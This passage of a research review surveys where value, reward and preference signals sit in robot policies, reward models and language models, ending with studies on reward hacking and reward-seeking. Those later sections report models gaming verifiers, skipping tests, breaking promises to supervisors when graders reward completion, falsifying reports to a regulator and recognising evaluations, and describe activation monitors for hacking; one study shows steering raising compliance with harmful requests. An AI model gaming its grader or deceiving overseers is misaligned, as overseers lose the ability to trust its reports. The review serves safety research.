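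Another possible explanation for Pi0's low score is that gradients from its newly added action expert disturbed the image encoder, which Driess and colleagues warn can happen to both the encoder and the language model. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) notes that Pi0 lost some of its ability to follow instructions during joint training, and that Pi0.5 kept more of it even though the expert's gradient still reached the whole network. If this disturbance caused Pi0's low score, the action objective would have changed the entire encoder, not just the layers near the output. Bhardwaj and colleagues' result for Pi0 counts against this explanation too.

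Researchers could test the squeezing idea directly by probing for success at every layer of both the vision-language model and the action expert. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) describes this kind of comparison for a different property, the correct answer to a question the robot must answer by moving.

### Goals in one part and coordinates in another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used activation patching in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* to find out which of these signals affect behaviour. They recorded the action expert's activations while Pi0.5 performed one task, then inserted them while the model was given a different scene and instruction. The robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes.

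They repeated the experiment on a real robot arm after moving the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres. With the inserted activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, whereas without them it went to the object. The activations apparently specified a location rather than an object.

The choice of task depends more on the vision-language model. Grant and colleagues removed the instruction and edited that model's activations at the positions where the instruction would have been. In four of the five architectures they tested, this restored the choice of goal, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. The fifth has no separate vision-language pathway.

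The division isn't complete. Probes identified the goal with 76.4 per cent accuracy in Pi0.5's vision-language model and 62.6 per cent in its action expert, so the expert still carries some information about the goal. In SmolVLA, a smaller policy, inserting another task's activations into the vision-language model usually made the robot stall rather than switch to that task.

Task progress seems easier to read than to control. Bhardwaj and colleagues added a vector to the first layer of Pi0.5's language model that should have advanced the progress reading by a fifth of the task. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's movements didn't become more like those from later in the task. They tried only one direction, layer and strength, so other interventions might work.

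### Why predicting value isn't enough for choosing actions

A representation can contain everything needed to predict value and still lack what the policy needs. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, illustrate this with an agent on a number line that can move one step left or right. It loses one point for every step it spends away from its goal. If s is its position, g the goal and γ the discount applied to each later step, the best achievable value is

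V = −(1 − γ^|s − g|) / (1 − γ)

The value depends only on the distance |s − g|. If the agent is at 5, goals at 4 and 6 have the same value, but the first requires a step left and the second a step right. A representation that keeps only the distance is therefore enough to predict the value perfectly, but not enough for the policy to choose a direction. The signed difference, s − g, is enough for both.

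Hyeon and colleagues measure what is missing with the action gap

Δ = I(A; G | S, Z)

where A is the best action, G the goal, S the state and Z the representation of the goal. The gap is the information that the full goal would still add about the best action once S and Z are known. If goals on the left and right are equally likely, the gap is 1 bit for the distance and 0 for the signed difference. They prove that, for any representation that determines the value,

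Δ = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

The first term is the uncertainty about the action that remains among goals of equal value, and the second is the part of that uncertainty the representation resolves. Predicting value more accurately doesn't reduce this gap.

They then built a small grid world with two movable cubes, where they could calculate every quantity exactly. Across many representations, the agent's success followed the action gap much more closely than the corresponding gap for value. The agent usually succeeded with a representation that kept only directions, even though the value couldn't be recovered from it, but usually failed with one that kept only the value.

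The same problem appears in larger simulated tasks. Some agents split the work between a planner, which proposes intermediate goals, and a controller, which chooses movements to reach them. Hyeon and colleagues trained the goal representation passed between the two either to predict value or together with the controller's actions. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task | Trained to predict value | Trained with actions |
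|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26 | 42 |
| Three cubes | 16 | 41 |
| Four cubes | 1 | 28 |
| Several household objects | 56 | 78 |
| Cubes, seen through a camera | 5 | 53 |

Poor planning doesn't explain the difference, because on the cube tasks the controller with the value-trained representation still did much worse when it received intermediate goals from a perfect planner. Poor value learning doesn't explain it either, since the estimated values rose reliably along successful paths.

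These results matter for agents in which the policy and the critic share an encoder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the critic loss dominates, the shared representation can become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when the two have separate encoders, the encoders learn to capture different information. A value loss and a policy loss can therefore shape the same encoder differently. In the number line example, we couldn't tell from a perfect value probe whether the agent was heading for 4 or 6.

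### How much a reward head can do

In the usual reward model for text, a language-model trunk produces the final hidden state h, and a linear head turns it into the reward r = w·h + b. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model, w contains 4,096 numbers, while the whole model has about eight billion weights. The difference in reward between two answers to a prompt is w·(h₁ − h₂), so the constant b cancels. The head therefore picks out one direction in the hidden state, that of w, and a change at right angles to w doesn't affect the reward.

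Such a head can't combine even two facts in some simple ways. Suppose a good assistant refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Let R be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, and let H be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. If h contained only these two numbers, the reward would be r = pR + qH + b, for some weights p and q and a constant b. The rewards for the two good cases, refusing a harmful request and answering a harmless one, add up to p + q + 2b. The rewards for the two bad cases have the same sum, so the head can't score both good cases above both bad ones. The trunk has to work out whether the response fits the request and put the result in h, so most of the judging must happen in the trunk.

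Some of what the trunk contributes comes from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differ systematically in the values they favour, and that their base models differ in the same way. The differences also appeared when the source and amount of preference data were controlled.

To find where the score forms, Nadaf applied the head's direction w to the residual stream after each layer. For each pair of answers, he recorded the depth at which the difference in score first reached half its final value. In Skywork, this happened on average between 90 and 93 per cent of the way through, or around layer 29 of 32. In ArmoRM, another reward model of the same size, the averages for different qualities ranged from 64 to 78 per cent, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair. ArmoRM's head scores 19 objectives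 and weights them according to the prompt, so the single direction Nadaf used for it is only an approximation.

These depths show where the score becomes readable along w, but the network can form the judgement in an earlier layer. Suppose w = (1, 0) and an early layer represents a good answer as (0, 4). The reading along w is 0. If a later layer turns this into (4, 0), the reading rises to 4, although that layer only moved an existing judgement onto w.

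Nadaf's patching experiments also suggest that the last layers depend heavily on earlier layers. For one pair of answers that differed in helpfulness, the final layer contributed most directly to Skywork's score, but swapping activations in the first layer changed the score most. For a pair that differed in correctness, attention in the middle layers had the largest effects. The first layer probably matters because it carries the words of the answer, not because it evaluates their quality. These experiments covered only one pair per quality, three per model, so they can't show where these effects typically occur.

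### The head and the learned goal

A value or reward head shows what its designers trained it to predict or score, which may not be the goal the policy learned. A reward model is usually a separate network from the policy it helps train. A critic may share the policy's encoder, but it is trained to predict future reward, regardless of why the policy acts as it does.

A robot policy tested by Bhardwaj and colleagues shows how the two could differ. They used a public version of Pi0.5, without further fine-tuning, that had learned to put a named fruit on a plate, among other tasks. When they changed the fruit named in the instruction, the robot reached for the original one in all ten trials. When they kept the instruction but swapped the positions of two objects, it picked up the correct fruit in only 3 of 18 trials and otherwise reached for the old location.

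This policy learned by imitation and has no value head. If someone had added one and trained it to predict whether the named fruit would reach the plate, it could have been accurate in scenes like those used in training, because going to the usual place and picking up the named fruit are the same behaviour there. The head would have been predicting what happened to the fruit, even though the policy was mostly going to the usual place.

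## In language models, where can value be read and where does it drive choice?

A language model in use has no value head, but its activations may still contain estimates of how well an answer is going or which option is best. Four studies from 2026 searched for such estimates layer by layer, then changed the activations to test whether this changed behaviour. The layers they identified range from the second in one model to nearly nine-tenths of the way through another. The results differ partly because the studies addressed different questions, although most use the word "value".

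Suppose a user offers a model a choice between a hard proof, which it would get right 40 per cent of the time, and a spelling check, which it would get right 99 per cent of the time. The model chooses the proof in eight trials out of ten. A probe for expected success should score the spelling check higher, but a probe for preference should score the proof higher. A third measure, how an option's expected result compares with the alternatives, can differ from both. If a model in a maze has a 10 per cent chance of escaping by going left and a 5 per cent chance by going right, left is the better option even though the model will probably fail, and the model may still go right.

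### Estimates of success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) define the value of an unfinished answer as the probability that the model will complete it correctly. They trained a small nonlinear probe to predict this value by temporal-difference learning. Training pulls the predictions at neighbouring tokens together and pulls the last prediction towards the actual result, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. If the probe predicts 0.5 after one token and 0.7 after the next, the difference of 0.2 counts as an error.

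Xu and colleagues then ranked the coordinates of the hidden state by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked from the probe's input. The probe predicted success about as well from less than 1 per cent of the coordinates as from all of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden state has 3,584 coordinates, 1 per cent is about 36. They call the remaining coordinates "value neurons", although each is one of the numbers in the residual stream.

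Another small set predicts changes in value. These are called "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. The researchers measured value at the end of each paragraph by having the model finish its answer several times from there and recording the share of correct results. A rise from 0.3 to 0.8 over one paragraph is a change of +0.5. In the examples shown, coordinate 1,517 of layer 5 peaked at key steps and dipped at mistakes. Over all layers of one model, however, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged only 0.28, even though the test left out small changes. The predictions still helped in search, where a probe chose among four possible continuations at each paragraph. Average accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, was 72.3 per cent with the probe and 66.1 per cent with random choice.

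Success is hard to predict before the model has written anything. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons gave an average AUROC of 0.67, while the length of the question alone gave 0.62. Some of the early signal may therefore come from features that make a question look hard. At the end of the answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

To test whether the model needs these coordinates, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent to zero, one layer at a time, in a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 across layers 2 to 5, and to 1.2 for layer 5 alone. Zeroing random coordinates instead left accuracy at an average of 74.6 per cent, and zeroing those that best predicted the next token left it at 76.4. On other tasks, zeroing value neurons in layer 2 cut accuracy on school mathematics from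 93.0 to 52.8 per cent but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than four points.

Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They warn that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different coordinates, and that the selected coordinates may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Zeroing a coordinate that is always large disturbs every later layer, whatever the coordinate encodes. When they zeroed coordinates chosen for their extreme activations, accuracy was still 76.0 per cent, while zeroing another kind of outlier gave 65.8 per cent. But they ran these checks only in layer 2, and zeroing value neurons did the most damage in layers 3 and 5. In layer 3, zeroing coordinates chosen by Wanda, a pruning method that uses both weights and activation sizes, lowered accuracy by 27 points, so large activations could explain part of the effect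 of zeroing value neurons in that layer.

Even without this problem, the ablation would show only that the model's mathematics depends on these coordinates. They may carry other information that the calculations need, and the model may never use an estimate of its own success.

Many of these coordinates probably predicted success before reinforcement learning began. By the paper's overlap figures, about 44 per cent of the top 1 per cent were the same in the base model and the trained version, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. This resembles the maze experiments, in which training seemed to build on an existing axis, but the overlap could also arise because coordinates with large activations persist from one model to the other.

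Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for the point in a text where the prospects of success improve. They constructed a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B as follows:

1. Another language model wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt.
2. Partway through, the player discovers the rule, and from then on satisfies it at the first attempt.
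3. In the first paragraph after the discovery, the researchers averaged Qwen's activations over the tokens after the dash and subtracted the average over the tokens before it.

The resulting "value axis" distinguished the two groups of tokens under 25 new rules with an AUROC above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22 of 36. This figure may be inflated, because the tokens after the dash also come later in the paragraph, both in the data used to construct the axis and in the test. The results on other material don't have this problem. Readings along the axis were usually higher for correct code than for corrupted versions of it. During mathematics problems, they dropped just before the model wrote a phrase such as "Wait" and changed its approach. Before the model gave its verdict, they also separated problems on which it would express confidence from those on which it would not, with an AUROC above 0.75.

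Steering along the axis at layer 21 changed the same behaviours. Steered towards high value, the model more often said that a partial solution would succeed, backtracked less and wrote code with fewer comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. When the model was asked whether the answer would be *incorrect*, steering towards high value made "yes" less likely, so the vector doesn't simply promote that word. Jiang and colleagues also found effects in the expected directions at several later layers, but they reported steering only from layer 20 upwards, so we can't tell from their results whether the influence begins earlier.

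### Better options that the agent does not take

Estimating the chance of success doesn't require comparing actions. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied the comparison of actions in agents that had to cross a grid of 25 cells. Each agent saw only the four neighbouring cells, but its prompt listed every free cell and obstacle discovered so far. The agents often went back and forth between the same cells. With Qwen2.5-7B, 81 per cent of runs contained such a loop, and only 13 per cent reached the goal.

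The researchers defined the value of a move as minus the length of the shortest path remaining after it, treating unseen cells as free. They trained linear probes to predict the values of all four moves from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The agent chose a worse move even though the probe ranked the best one first in 58.3 per cent of states for Qwen2.5-7B, 37.5 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 34.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B. It chose the best move when the probe ranked a worse one first in at most 1.8 per cent of states.

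Luo and colleagues found a similar gap, which they call "value-policy dissociation", in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They estimated the value of clicking on each product by letting the model continue 40 times from that click and averaging the final rewards. In 40 to 44 per cent of comparisons, the probe identified the better product but the model chose the worse one. The reverse happened in 8 to 13 per cent.

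The probes were right in about 98 per cent of states or more, so the grid percentages are almost the same as the agents' error rates. The probes had also learned from 1,200 maps labelled with the right answers, while the models had only instructions. A probe could combine information about the map that the model never combines. However, these probes are linear, and they ranked moves correctly even where an obstacle made the straight route misleading. The activations must therefore contain something close to the true distances, but this does not show whether the model treats them as values.

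Luo and colleagues tried to change the agents' choices in two ways, by steering along the probe's direction and by using a direction learned from natural changes in value. A small example shows why the results can differ. Let v be the advantage of going left over going right, and n an unrelated habit, such as a tendency to repeat the last move. Suppose a layer holds the two numbers

h = (v + n, n)

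A probe can recover v exactly from h = (v + n, n) by subtracting the second number from the first. But suppose later layers add the two numbers, and the agent goes left only if the sum, v + 2n, is positive. With v = 1 and n = −2, h is (−1, −2). The probe reads 1, which favours left, but the sum is −3, so the agent goes right.

The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 4 adds (2, −2) to h. The sum stays at −3, so the agent still goes right. If v had been larger by 4, h would have changed by (4, 0). Adding that vector raises the sum to 1, so the agent goes left. The best direction for reading a value can therefore differ from the direction in which the activations move when the value changes.

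The researchers' method, Natural Value Transport, estimates the second kind of direction. From pairs of cases with value difference Δv and activation difference Δh, it finds the matrix B that minimises

Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

where the last term keeps B small. In the grid, the pairs are prompts that differ only in whether one cell is blocked. Multiplying B by a desired change in value gives the vector to add.

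Steering along the probe's direction had little effect when the researchers sized the edit to change the probe's reading by a set amount. Longer vectors worked at some layers, but not in a consistent pattern. The transport vectors moved the agents' preferences more reliably, mainly in later layers, and shuffled or random vectors of the same length did not reproduce this. When a probe chose the action to favour at each step and a transport vector pushed the model towards it, success on 100 new maps rose from 14 to 30 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58 to 64 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59 to 68 for Qwen2.5-32B. The average WebShop reward rose by 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the grid, the controller also replaced moves into known obstacles with the legal move the probe ranked highest, so some of the gain there may have come from the probe choosing directly.

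Jiang and colleagues have more direct evidence that confidence in success is separate from the choice between options. They gave Qwen3-8B lists of words to choose from and steered the activations on one word in the user's message. Steering along the value axis didn't make the model choose that word more often, but steering along the "boundary axis" raised the rate from 37.7 to 44.1 per cent. The boundary axis contrasts the first paragraph written after positive feedback with the one before it, and the researchers interpret it as a general measure of how good something is.

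They also used DPO to train copies of the model to choose a particular word. After training, that word scored highest on the value axis in 35.9 per cent of trials when it appeared in the model's own reply, up from 24.1 per cent. When it appeared in the user's list, the rate hardly changed (19.3 to 20.2 per cent). Readings for the same word depended on whose text it was in, even at the same layer. The value axis therefore seems more like an estimate of how the model's own reply is going than a measure of how attractive the word is.

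### What the model prefers

Preferences need not follow any outside standard of success. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, therefore defined them by what a model chooses. They repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B two tasks from a pool of 6,000 and let it decide which to complete. From these choices they gave each task a utility μ, such that

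P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ converts a difference into a probability using the standard bell curve. Equal utilities give 50 per cent, and an advantage of 1 gives 84. A linear probe then learned to predict a task's utility from the activations at the token that closes the user's message. The probe's weights form the "preference vector".

The probe worked best at layer 32 of 62. Its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.83 when the probe's training data left out the task's topic. A probe on a separate model's summary of the text did worse, so topic and wording don't fully explain the probe's accuracy. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, applied the method to Gemma before its assistant training. The correlation on new topics was 0.63 for that model, compared with 0.82 for the finished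 assistant. Pretraining therefore supplies part of the information, although a base model doesn't choose tasks the way an assistant does.

To steer a choice, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. At layer 23, an edit 6 per cent the size of the usual activation raised the probability of choosing the first task to about 99 per cent, and reversing the signs lowered it to about 1 per cent. A random vector had no effect. Steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, and the effect disappeared above layer 35.

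In the earlier report, using the direction from layer 31, where the probe was most accurate, shifted choices by only about 17 per cent, even though the test pairs had no firm favourite. The experiments differ in other ways too, but a researcher who tried only that layer could easily have concluded that the representation has little effect on choices.

The vector affects more than choices between tasks. Adding it to all tokens at layer 25 raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent. The vector may therefore reflect a general willingness to act as well as a ranking of tasks.

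The probe's readings also depend on the character the model is playing. With no special instructions, the probe scored replies to harmful requests 4.52 points lower than replies to similar harmless ones. When a prompt told Gemma to be a cruel character who enjoys suffering, replies to harmful requests scored 1.15 points higher. Steering with the vector could make the cruel character choose helpful tasks, so the vector doesn't simply measure obedience to such a prompt. The difference shrank but did not reverse when the researchers read the probe at the end of the user's message or used a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

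The probe also does not reliably track a hostile character's preferences. In the later study, its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the cruel character's utilities. In the earlier report, a probe from a neighbouring layer and token had a correlation of −0.16 for a character with the same name and a similar description. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be sadistic, the probe fitted to the ordinary assistant had a correlation of −0.10 with the new model's utilities. A high reading can therefore mean that a malicious character likes a harmful task, and after fine-tuning the readings may reveal very little about the model's preferences.

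### Why reading and driving peak at different depths

The table shows the layers where each kind of reading and intervention worked, with the model's total number of layers in brackets. For the comparisons of moves and products, the table gives the layers that Luo and colleagues used to control the agents, numbered from zero.

| Question | Model | Layers for reading | Layers for intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
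| Will the answer be correct? | Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning (28) | 2–4, similar at others tested | 2–5, by zeroing value neurons |
| Is the current approach working? | Qwen3-8B (36) | 21–22 | 21 and several later ones |
| Which move is better? | Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 19 | 21 |
| Which move is better? | GPT-OSS-20B (24) | 17 | 20 |
| Which move is better? | Qwen2.5-32B (64) | 51 | 50 |
| Which product is better? | Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 17 | 21 |
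| Which product is better? | GPT-OSS-20B (24) | 17 | 15 |
| Which product is better? | Qwen2.5-32B (64) | 36 | 51 |
| Which task does the model prefer? | Gemma-3-27B (62) | 32 | 17–26, best at 23 |
| Which task does the model prefer? | Qwen-3.5-122B (48) | 38 | None found |

The table lists very different layers for versions of Qwen2.5-7B, but this doesn't mean that the model estimates success early and compares options late. Xu and colleagues could predict success at many depths but concentrated on early layers. Zeroing part of an early layer also disrupts the later computations that depend on it, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model uses an estimate of success in layers 2 to 5.

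In Gemma, probes read value best nine layers after the layer where steering worked best, largely because the two measurements used different tokens. Suppose a network computes a task's appeal on the task's own tokens by layer 10, copies the result to the final token at layer 20, and uses it to choose at layer 25. Steering on the task's tokens can then affect the choice only before layer 20. A probe on the final token works only from layer 20, but it may keep working up to the last layer because the copy can stay in the residual stream after the network has used it. Steering would therefore seem to peak before reading. If the tokens were swapped, the order could reverse, because a probe on the task's tokens would work from layer 10, while steering on the final token would work only between layers 20 and 25.

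Gilg and colleagues tested this flow of information with activation patching. They ran a pair of tasks in one order, copied the activation at the token closing the user's message, and inserted it into a run with the order reversed. The model should switch tasks if that activation carries the choice. Patching a single layer almost never switched the choice up to layer 24, did so more than half the time from layer 28 to layer 34, and almost never did at layer 35. The probe read the preference at this token best at layer 32, which is within the range where patching was effective. The preference was still readable after layer 34, although patching rarely changed the choice there.

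When the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the inserted activation still switched the choice in about 31 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent for the original tasks. Some of the signal therefore seems to mean only "the first task" or "the second task", whatever the tasks are. A probe or patch at this point could pick up a decision the model has already made, as well as the evaluation behind it.

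Luo and colleagues read and changed the same tokens, so token position can't explain why their steering layer came after the reading layer in four of six cases. The information may become readable before the network has converted it into the form that determines the action. Steering may also work better near the output because fewer layers remain to counteract the edit. The gap is fifteen layers for Qwen2.5-32B in the shop, but the others are only one to four layers and may depend on how the researchers selected the layers.

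The directions that represent value also change with depth. In Qwen3-8B, the value axes before and after layer 13 are nearly at right angles. In Gemma, the preference vectors from early layers are nearly at right angles to those from late layers, and they share a common direction only from about layer 26 onward. A vector that tracks value well in one layer may therefore represent something else, or very little, when added to another.

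Sometimes a value can be read accurately from a model, but steering has little effect at any layer tested. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the preference probe's correlation was 0.95, higher than in Gemma, but steering at that layer moved the probability of choosing a task by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much stronger edits moved it by no more than 17 points. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks and six layers. Gilg and colleagues suspect that the model is harder to steer with a single vector because it sends different tokens through different subnetworks. Task progress in the robot policies was also easier to read than to control.

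In Gemma, erasing the preference vector from every token left 98 to 99 per cent of choices unchanged, even at layer 23, where adding it controlled choices almost completely. Erasing a random direction changed more choices. The model can evidently choose without this vector, so even the layer where steering works best may not be where the model normally makes its choices.

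## Can probes detect reward hacking and reward-seeking?

Existing probes can detect reward hacking in some coding tasks with high accuracy, and others detect signs that a model represents itself as being graded. A preference vector can show which task a model favours, but the value and preference directions found so far don't isolate whether the model favours it because it predicts a high score. Researchers have so far relied mainly on observing behaviour to test whether a model would act differently if it predicted that its grader would reward something else.

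### Information, act and disposition

A probe for "reward" could target information about what scores well, the act of reward hacking, or reward-seeking as a disposition. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, an automatic scorer in a test, or a monitor that checks a model in use. A model that gets high scores without representing the scoring process is not reward-seeking. The definition covers models that treat approval as an end in itself and models that pursue it for a further purpose, such as avoiding modification. Reward-seeking is defined for a given kind of input, since a model might respond to graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary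 conversation.

Three imaginary coding agents show how the targets come apart:

- One agent registers that it could pass the tests by editing them, but repairs the code instead, and would do so whatever it believed about its grader. It has information about reward and nothing else.
- Another has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" wherever it meets them. It commits the act from habit, without representing a grader.
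- A third writes single quotes against its user's wishes because it believes its grader rewards them. In fact nothing checks the quotes. This agent is reward-seeking, although it exploits no flaw in the scoring and its belief about the reward is false.

We often can't tell from a model's outputs why it hacked its reward. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes models that had to work out a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but instead listed the label of each example, which passed an imperfect checker. This is reward hacking, but the models could have produced the same lists out of habit or by reasoning about the checker.

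### Measuring reward-seeking from behaviour

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, changed what models believed about their graders and measured how much the models' behaviour changed as a result. They fine-tuned the models on thousands of synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, memos and papers, that treat the grader's preference as a fact. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond to it, so a model can't just imitate behaviour described in them.

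Changing one belief isn't enough. Suppose a model learns that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, over ordinary for-loops. It may infer that users like comprehensions too, and write them for the users' sake. In early trials with a single belief, the method failed to distinguish models trained to please different authorities. The final version sets two authorities against each other:

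1. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader G prefers a feature f, while another authority D, such as the developer, prefers its opposite.
2. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers record the rate R at which f appears.

The grader gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

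If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Since a rate near 0 or 100 per cent can't move much further, Højmark and colleagues usually replace each rate R with its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)). On this scale, the gap between 50 and 90 per cent is 2.2 and the gap between 90 and 99 per cent is 2.4, although the first is 40 percentage points and the second only 9.

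A simple model makes clear what the gap measures. Let g be 1 if the model believes that the grader prefers f and −1 if it believes the opposite, and let d be the same for the other authority. Suppose the log-odds of writing f are

a·g + b·d

where a and b are the model's sensitivities to the two beliefs. The first copy has log-odds of a − b and the second b − a, so the gap is 2(a − b). A gap of zero can mean that the model ignores both authorities or that it gives them equal weight. The gap can grow because a rises, because b falls, or because both grow in proportion.

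### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They used three neutral choices of Python style: comprehensions or for-loops, single or double quotes, and handling errors gracefully or stopping at once. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, which served as a control with little relevance to coding. With six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions, each checkpoint required 36 fine-tuned models.

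The grader's gap over every other authority, averaged over 14 sets of coding tests, rose from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The rise was clearest on short Python problems and on a test about keeping promises. Results were mixed on coding exercises from a public benchmark and on ethical dilemmas.

The small gaps between the other authorities are a useful control, but they don't rule out every alternative. Later checkpoints might merely have absorbed the documents better. All the sensitivities would then have grown in proportion, which would widen a positive grader gap but leave gaps near zero still near zero. The researchers examined this explanation separately, as well as the possibility that longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chance to recall the documents. They concluded that neither accounted for the rise.

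They then replaced code style with honesty. In the promise test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't complete its task without it. The documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty, or the reverse. The rates of broken promises, in per cent, were:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
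|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

Before this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty almost ended the behaviour. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

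### Does the gap measure the right thing?

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, every version favoured the authority it had learned to please. On three other sets of tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and note that this version was still more inclined towards users than the original model.

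They also tested two models that another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to reward-hack. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, another public model, the gaps were 2 and 15 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that Redwood had also judged that its Kimi model had internalised hacking less strongly than its gpt-oss model.

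The versions trained to please a known authority show that the gap responds to a disposition the researchers deliberately created. Redwood's models show that training on reward hacking can strengthen reward-seeking, but nobody knew in advance how reward-seeking those models were. The size of the effect also varies greatly between models, so knowing that a model reward hacks is a poor substitute for measuring how reward-seeking it is.

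### No such effect in Olmo 3

The rise in o3 could be a general result of reinforcement learning or specific to one company's training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) did not find the same rise in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests, provides the reward.

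The o3 study followed four checkpoints from a run without safety training, whereas Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO before its RLVR stage. The developers also used different training tasks and graders, and either could affect how much a model gains by tracking what its grader checks. vigji instilled the beliefs by training adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original network unchanged, while OpenAI fine-tuned all of o3's weights. Adapters alone are unlikely to explain the null result, because Højmark and colleagues used them for gpt-oss-120b and still found large gaps.

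A null result could also mean that the model didn't learn the documents' claims well. In the original study, models rarely recalled the documents in some environments, which would shrink the gap whatever the model's disposition. But if Olmo 3 did come to believe the claims, its result is evidence that RLVR doesn't always make models more reward-seeking. So far, only one training run has shown the rise.

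Another measurement of Olmo 3 shows why awareness of being evaluated shouldn't be used as a measure of the disposition to side with a grader. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that the model almost never remarked during pretraining that it might be in a test (about 1 per cent). Such remarks became more common with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with DPO and increased again with RLVR. They were roughly twice as common in one 32-billion-parameter version as in another that differed only in having about three weeks less RLVR. Recognising a test is different from knowing what a grader will reward, and the remarks were measured on safety benchmarks rather than on questions of code style. Still, RLVR seems to have made Olmo more aware of evaluation without making it side more with its grader.

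### A probe that learned which adapter was in use

A probe for reward hacking is trained on labelled activations, and the labels largely determine what it detects. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) labelled activations by the training that the model had received. For each of three language models with seven or eight billion weights, they trained a "hack" adapter on examples of reward hacking and a "control" adapter on ordinary instructions. They then ran each model on the same prompts with each adapter.

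The monitor reads the residual stream in the model's last four layers. For each layer, a sparse autoencoder converts the activations into 8,000 features, few of which are active at once, and a linear classifier estimates which adapter produced the activations. The monitor averages these estimates over tokens and layers and raises an alarm when the average reaches 0.5.

To test transfer, Wilhelm and colleagues trained more adapters on mixtures of the two kinds of data, without retraining the monitor. They compared the monitor's output with GPT-4o's judgement of whether each answer was a hack. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of the monitor's flags that are correct with the share of hacks it detects, and has a maximum of 1.

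| Hacking examples in training (per cent) | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

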